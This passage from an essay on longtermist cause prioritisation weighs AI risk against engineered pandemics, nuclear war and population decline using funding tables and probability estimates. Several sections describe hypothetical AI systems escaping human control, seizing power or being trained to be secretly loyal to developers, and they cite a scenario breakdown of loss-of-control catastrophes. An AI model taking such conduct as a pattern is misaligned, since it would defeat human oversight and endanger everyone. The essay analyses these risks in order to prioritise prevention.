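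One of his assumptions exaggerates the harm of short delays. His model assumes a constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year. This fits an average of 40 years of remaining life, but it would mean about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. In the example above, using that death rate would cut the nine-year wait to almost nothing. Present-focused reasoning can therefore support a long delay or almost none, depending on how many people would die in the meantime and how fast safety improves.

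In *Full speed ahead* (2026), the statistician Olle Häggström called the paper an argument for accelerating AI and found that position "abhorrent". In replies to comments on the paper, Bostrom has said he would not defend as correct the view that only existing people count, though it might be part of a more plausible view.

### Do people hold these beliefs together?

If concern for present lives is enough to make extinction risk a priority, we would expect many people to worry about extinction without being longtermists. Nanda and Karnofsky are two examples, and *“Longtermist causes” is a tricky classification* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that many people now working on AI risk and pandemics are not much motivated by the long-term future. However, the post is one person's description of a community and gives no survey results. Surveys that use the classification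 it criticises, counting everyone who favours AI safety as a supporter of "longtermist causes", can't show whether those people care about the far future.

Surveys of the public mostly measure how popular each idea is. In *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism*, Rethink Priorities (2024) surveyed about 1,200 British adults on how much they liked various causes and movements. AI safety, pandemic preparedness and reducing global catastrophic risk came top, and longtermism came last. Rethink Priorities estimated that about 70% of people would prefer effective giving, the next lowest item, to longtermism. In a separate study of about 2,100 American adults, longtermism did worst whether people saw the name, a description or both.

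These results suggest that campaigners can win support for AI safety without mentioning the far future, an approach *EA and Longtermism* (Zabel, 2023) had recommended for recruiting people to work on existential risk. But the results don't show whether people who like AI safety are more likely to like longtermism. If 60% of people like AI safety and 30% like longtermism, the second group could fall entirely inside the first or entirely outside it.

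The earlier message tests that MacAskill cited against Alexander, also by Rethink Priorities, have the same limit. In those tests, "long-term risk" was more popular than "existential risk", and one of the three best messages was about a good future for "the children of their children". AI came last among about ten risks that people wanted the government to prepare for. The later British result for AI safety looks very different, but it measured whether people liked the cause, not whether they wanted the government to put it first. Shulman and Thornley cite another survey, by Caviola and colleagues (2022), in which people tended to judge that creating happy people is good. The survey did not establish whether those people were also more worried about extinction.

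Schubert and colleagues' experiments come closer to measuring a link. They randomly chose who saw the reminder about long-term consequences, so its effect is evidence that thinking about the future changes how bad extinction seems, though not that anyone would spend more to prevent it. Their result for people who already put existential risk first does associate a belief with a priority, but it comes from only 28 people and can't show whether the belief or the priority came first.

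A better survey would ask each respondent how much future lives count, how likely an AI catastrophe is, and which causes they would fund. Researchers could then check whether people who give future lives no weight still put extinction risk first when they believe the danger is high.

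## When would AI not be the first priority?

For a longtermist, the case for prioritising AI is stronger than for any other risk. Ord, the 2022 tournament's experts and its superforecasters all rated AI the most likely of the main risks to end humanity's future. An AI system that seized control could stop survivors from rebuilding, and a ruler who used AI to hold power might never lose it, so an AI catastrophe would probably destroy more of the future than a nuclear war. AI can also make other dangers worse, such as by helping terrorists design a pathogen. There may also be little time to act. If someone builds superintelligence in 2035, work on making it safe has to happen before then, whereas people can still work on preventing pandemics in 2100.

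Many people who work on existential risk find this convincing. In his 2022 reply to Alexander, MacAskill guessed that the typical person in the field attributed the large majority of the risk to AI, and said that he did too. 80,000 Hours has ranked AI first since 2016, and in 2025 it decided to focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. Its *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) explains that AGI might arrive within a decade and that laws and norms for it are not yet in place. It calls the decision a bet and accepts that it will leave other risks more neglected. In September 2026, 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* listed loss of control over AI first, followed by extreme concentration of power, engineered pandemics and conflict between great powers.

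This agreement is weak evidence that AI should come first, because people who fear AI are more likely to join the field, and many of them learned about the risks from the same few books and organisations.

### If an AI catastrophe is less likely than people claim

Ord's estimates and the tournament experts' medians both make an AI catastrophe about three times as likely as one from engineered pathogens. Suppose either catastrophe would destroy the whole future, and $100 million would remove the same share of either risk. Someone who starts from these figures should then put engineered pandemics first if they think the AI estimate is more than three times too high. Someone who starts from the superforecasters' lower figures would have to think the AI estimate is more than 38 times too high, so AI's first place is less secure on the higher estimates.

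In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a reason to expect slower change. They think AI will keep improving quickly and will transform society, but at a pace that depends mostly on how fast people and organisations adapt. For instance, AI might speed up the discovery of new drugs, but clinical trials would still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks with easily checked results and its progress on long, open-ended ones. In their first tests of AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. If AI can't yet direct its own research, a sudden jump to superintelligence is less likely, and people should have longer to notice and correct dangerous systems.

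But these bottlenecks mostly slow down people who follow rules. A hospital has to wait for regulators before using a drug that AI designed, whereas a terrorist needs no approval to release a virus. The argument is therefore a stronger reason to lower estimates of the risk of a sudden AI takeover than of the risk of misuse. The test also used 2026 models, and later ones may do better.

Kapoor and colleagues expect powerful models to remain widely available, so they want many kinds of defence besides making AI systems share human goals. They consider society's resilience the most neglected kind. A longtermist who agreed might fund disease surveillance or more secure power grids before funding more research on AI systems' goals.

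### Where the money already goes

Even if AI is the largest risk, the next dollar might do more good on another problem. 80,000 Hours compares problems by scale, neglectedness and solvability. In the donor's formula, scale covers the probability of a catastrophe and how much it would destroy, while neglectedness and solvability determine what share of the risk extra money removes.

AI safety is much less neglected than it was. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder in the field. The table shows its grants as of September 2026, from its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

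| Grants for | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and training new people | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders whose expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, up from about $570 million in 2025. The total counts some grants twice and includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which by November had not published a list of the AI grants it was finalising in June. It also excludes AI companies' spending on their own safety research. 80,000 Hours estimates that work to prevent engineered pandemics receives $1 billion to $2 billion a year.

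To see how much these figures could matter, suppose that doubling the spending on any risk reduces that risk by the same proportion, and that either catastrophe would destroy the whole future. The value of the next dollar is then proportional to the probability of the catastrophe divided by current spending on that risk. The table applies this rule first to Coefficient Giving's 2026 grants, then to the wider totals of $1.85 billion for AI and $1.5 billion for pandemics.

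| Probability of an AI catastrophe | Coefficient Giving's grants | Wider totals |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times that of a pandemic (Ord, experts) | Pandemics lead by 2.2 to 1 | AI leads by 2.4 to 1 |
| 38 times that of a pandemic (superforecasters) | AI leads by 5.7 to 1 | AI leads by 31 to 1 |

On Ord's figures, whether AI or pandemics come first depends on which spending the donor counts. If government health agencies already fund the best pandemic work, the donor should use the wider totals, which include those agencies' spending. If the agencies ignore extinction-level threats, the donor should give their spending less weight, which favours pandemics.

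The growth in AI funding is only a weak reason to switch to biosecurity. Since 2024, Coefficient Giving has increased its AI grants about sixfold and its biosecurity grants at least fivefold, so by this rule the case for AI has weakened very little relative to biosecurity.

There are some signs that extra money for reducing AI risk now achieves less. Coefficient Giving encourages organisations it already supports to spend more on computing power and higher salaries, and a dollar that raises a researcher's pay probably does less than one that pays for a new researcher. It also says staff time, not money, is the main limit on its impact. But higher pay may be the only way to attract people from AI companies, and experiments on large models are expensive. Before the 2026 increase, Coefficient Giving had described efforts to reduce the risks as "profoundly underfunded". Nobody has measured how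 much risk the last $100 million removed, so whether extra money now achieves less is a matter of judgement.

### What it might cost to reduce pandemic risk

Millett and Snyder-Beattie based their $250 billion, century-long health-system programme on a World Bank estimate of $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year. The World Bank expected better health systems to prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed the programme would cut extinction risk by only 1%, because anyone trying to kill everybody would design a pathogen to get past medical defences.

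They estimated the risk itself in three ways:

- An informal survey at a 2008 conference gave median estimates of 0.05% for extinction from a natural pandemic by 2100 and 2% from an engineered one.
- A study of research on dangerous viruses implied a 0.016% to 0.8% chance each year that an accident or deliberate misuse causes a pandemic. They assumed that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would be an existential catastrophe.
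- In records of past wars and terrorist attacks, the number of events falls steadily as the death toll rises. Extending this pattern gives about a 1 in 70,000 chance that a biological attack kills more than 5 billion people. They assumed one attack a year, and that a tenth of attacks this deadly would lead to extinction.

| Method | Chance of extinction per century | Cost per life-year saved |
|---|---|---|
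| Survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.13 to $5 |
| Laboratory research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 |
| Past wars and attacks | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 |

Multiplying the 0.014% chance by the 1% reduction and by the 10<sup>16</sup> life-years that extinction would destroy gives 14 billion life-years for $250 billion, or about $18 each.

Thorstad objects that the estimate ignores every other danger to humanity. Its inputs are also weakly supported. The worst biological attack in the records killed about 30,000 people, so the third method extends the pattern to events more than 100,000 times deadlier. Millett and Snyder-Beattie themselves call the second method's figure of 1 in 10,000 somewhat arbitrary.

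The estimate may also make pandemic work look too expensive, because much cheaper options exist. In 2017, the unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year. The equivalent body for chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million. Making the biological unit ten times larger would cost under $1 billion over a century. This expansion would have to remove only about 0.004% of the extinction risk to achieve as much per dollar as the health-system programme. This affects the ranking because Greaves and MacAskill's figures, which put AI far ahead, use the health-system programme as the pandemic option.

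A longtermist who thinks AI is the greater danger could still put biosecurity first because its methods are more likely to work. Engineers can test today whether a mask or an air filter stops small particles, and the result will hold for pathogens nobody has made yet. But researchers can't fully test a method for controlling a superintelligent AI until such an AI exists.

### Nuclear weapons and war between great powers

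Nuclear security has by far the least philanthropic money. The forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* lists total grants of $83.7 million in 2018 and $27.2 million in 2021. The MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest funders, then left the field. In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, Toma (2022) expected its exit to leave a gap of about $5 million a year after accounting for new funders.

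In January 2026, the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, a group of foundations, announced the results of its first open call. Carnegie Corporation's *Twelve organizations receive $5.4 million in grants* (2026) reports that 12 of nearly 500 proposed projects received money. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* adds that the promising proposals came to over $68 million, so the consortium could fund about 8% of them by value. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed an average of about twice the consortium's $5.4 million to AI safety each day.

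Governments spend far more than foundations on nuclear security, but their funding is not always reliable. nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026) reports that the United States and China, which together account for 45% of the International Atomic Energy Agency's budget, have been paying late. In June, its head warned that the agency might be unable to meet its legal obligations, which include checking that countries are not secretly building weapons. New START, the last major treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, has also expired, and nobody is negotiating a replacement.

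For a longtermist, the priority of nuclear war depends mainly on how likely survivors are to recover, because few people expect such a war to cause extinction. Low funding alone does not put it above AI, but it does strengthen the case for nuclear work. If a nuclear catastrophe is 100 times less likely than an AI one to destroy the future, but work to prevent it receives a 200th of the money, the rule above puts nuclear work ahead by 2 to 1.

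War also contributes to other risks. Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that states used biological weapons in both world wars and developed them during the Cold War, and they expect any reduction in conflict between great powers to lower the risk from biotechnology. A country at war, or afraid of one, may also rush to deploy AI systems before testing them properly. In 2025, 80,000 Hours stopped listing nuclear weapons separately and included them under great power conflict, explaining in *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* that they are a major part of the most worrying wars between great powers.

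An invented example shows how preventing war could come first. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a great-power war this century, and that such a war would raise the risk of an existential catastrophe by four percentage points through AI, one through pathogens and one through nuclear weapons. War then accounts for 1.2 points of existential risk. Reducing the chance of war by a tenth would remove 0.12 points, slightly more than the 0.1 points removed by cutting a 10% AI risk by 1%. Two-thirds of the benefit would come from preventing AI catastrophes.

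It is hard to find a project that makes such a war a tenth less likely. Thousands of diplomats already work to keep the peace, and a private donor has little influence over presidents and generals. Longview funds unofficial talks that keep rival powers in contact when official diplomacy has stopped, but nobody can show how many wars such talks prevent. Preventing war could reduce total risk more than any single AI project, but the results are harder to predict.

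Some projects have a clearer aim, such as ending launch on warning in peacetime. Under this policy, a country fires its missiles before incoming ones land, so its leaders have only minutes to decide whether an alarm is real. Ending it would give them longer, whether a false alarm came from an old radar or a new AI system. Longview also funds research on whether AI could help one country find and destroy another's nuclear weapons, which might tempt either side to strike first. Going into 2026, Longview had six grantmakers for AI and four for nuclear weapons, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. The field's funding is divided much less evenly.

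### AI risk is several problems

"AI risk" includes dangers that need different work, though people often rank it as a single item. Researchers study how to shape an AI system's goals and monitor what it does to prevent it from escaping human control. Those methods would not stop a small group from using obedient AI to take over a country, and could even help the group, because a system that follows every order would also follow orders to seize power. Preventing such a takeover requires limits on who can command powerful systems, and ways to detect whether developers have trained a system to be secretly loyal to them. The best defences against biological weapons designed with AI may be vaccines, air filters and checks on who buys synthetic DNA.

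The table shows how *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 essay written for an Open Philanthropy contest, divides up the risk. Its estimates all assume that someone develops AGI by 2070.

| Outcome | Through loss of control | Through other AI catastrophes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity never recovers | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Humanity recovers | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
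| Total | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |

The 26% comes from forecasts on Metaculus, a prediction website. They gave a 38% chance that the world's population will fall by at least 10% within five years at some point before 2100, and a 46% chance that AI would be the cause of such a catastrophe. Multiplying these gives 17%, and dividing that by an assumed 65% chance of AGI by 2070 gives 26%. The essay also describes 16 scenarios, which differ in how fiercely developers compete, how fast AI improves, whether one system or several dominate, and whether those systems share human goals. Each has a guess for how often loss of control would be the cause and how often humanity would recover. By these guesses, loss of control causes only about a third of the catastrophes, but humanity fails to recover from 63% of those, compared with 36% of the others.

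The split is more useful than the total. The 38% total is nearly twice the chance that the tournament's experts gave to a catastrophe of about that size. Using their 20% instead would lower the two existential figures to about 3.1% and 3.3%, but leave them almost equal. However, the split is based on personal guesses without ranges, and it counts mixed cases, such as a war that a misaligned AI helped to start, as loss of control. The calculation also starts from deaths, so it probably undercounts seizures of power that kill few people.

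If the split is even roughly right, someone can put AI first and still have no reason to prefer research on controlling AI systems. 80,000 Hours thinks preventing AI-enabled power grabs could be even more important to work on than preventing AI takeover, partly because so few people work on it. But it also says power grabs might be only a small extra problem if society dealt with the other dangers on 80,000 Hours' list.

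Pandemic defence can count as AI work for the same reason. It would protect people from AI-designed pathogens and deprive a hostile AI of one way to kill people. Some organisations already treat the two fields as overlapping. 80,000 Hours still covers biosecurity where AI increases the danger, and the OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme includes protection against biological threats. Some of the money in Manifund's total for AI safety may therefore pay for biosecurity, which would make pandemic work slightly less neglected than the earlier comparison implies.

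### A shrinking population

A longtermist might also worry more about low birth rates than about any sudden disaster. In *After the Spike* (2025), Spears and Geruso argue that the world's population will peak within decades and then shrink for as long as couples average fewer than about two children. They think this would be a great loss, because fewer people would live good lives and fewer would make discoveries that benefit everyone else.

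At the projected 1.66 children per woman, each generation would be about a fifth smaller than the one before. A population of 10 billion would fall to 1 billion in roughly 300 years and to about 10 million in 900. On the total view, if the future would otherwise contain 10<sup>14</sup> lives, this decline would be almost as great a loss as extinction.

But the decline would be slow, so many later generations could still reverse it. It would also have to continue in nearly every culture. If a group that made up 1% of the population kept having three children per woman, and its descendants did the same, it would grow a hundredfold in about 400 years. In practice, many of the descendants might have fewer children, like the people around them, so this gives some reason to doubt that the decline would continue but doesn't rule it out.

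Population decline could therefore plausibly take priority over AI only for someone who accepts the total view, expects no transformative AI for centuries and doubts that later generations will solve the problem. Most people who put AI first expect it to change the economy, and perhaps human life, long before the population falls far. 80,000 Hours doesn't include population decline on its main list of problems.

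### When skills matter more than the ranking

Personal fit is a further reason someone might choose a career working on a lower-ranked risk. 80,000 Hours suggests that a person may have 100 times as much impact in a role that suits them better. It gives no data for that figure, but a much smaller difference could change which risk someone should work on. If AI leads pandemics by 2.4 to 1, as in the earlier comparison, an immunologist who would be three times as effective in biosecurity as in AI safety would do more good by staying in biosecurity.

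The number of people already working on each risk matters too. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and only tens on many other risks. The thousandth researcher will probably add less than the twentieth, and someone who explores a neglected risk may discover that it deserves far more attention. For these reasons, 80,000 Hours doesn't think that everyone who wants to do the most good should work on AI, and it would welcome a new organisation that gives careers advice on biosecurity or nuclear security.

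This reason is much weaker for donors, because their money can pay for other people's skills. A foundation whose staff know nothing about AI can hire people who understand it, or give through a fund that already employs such people.
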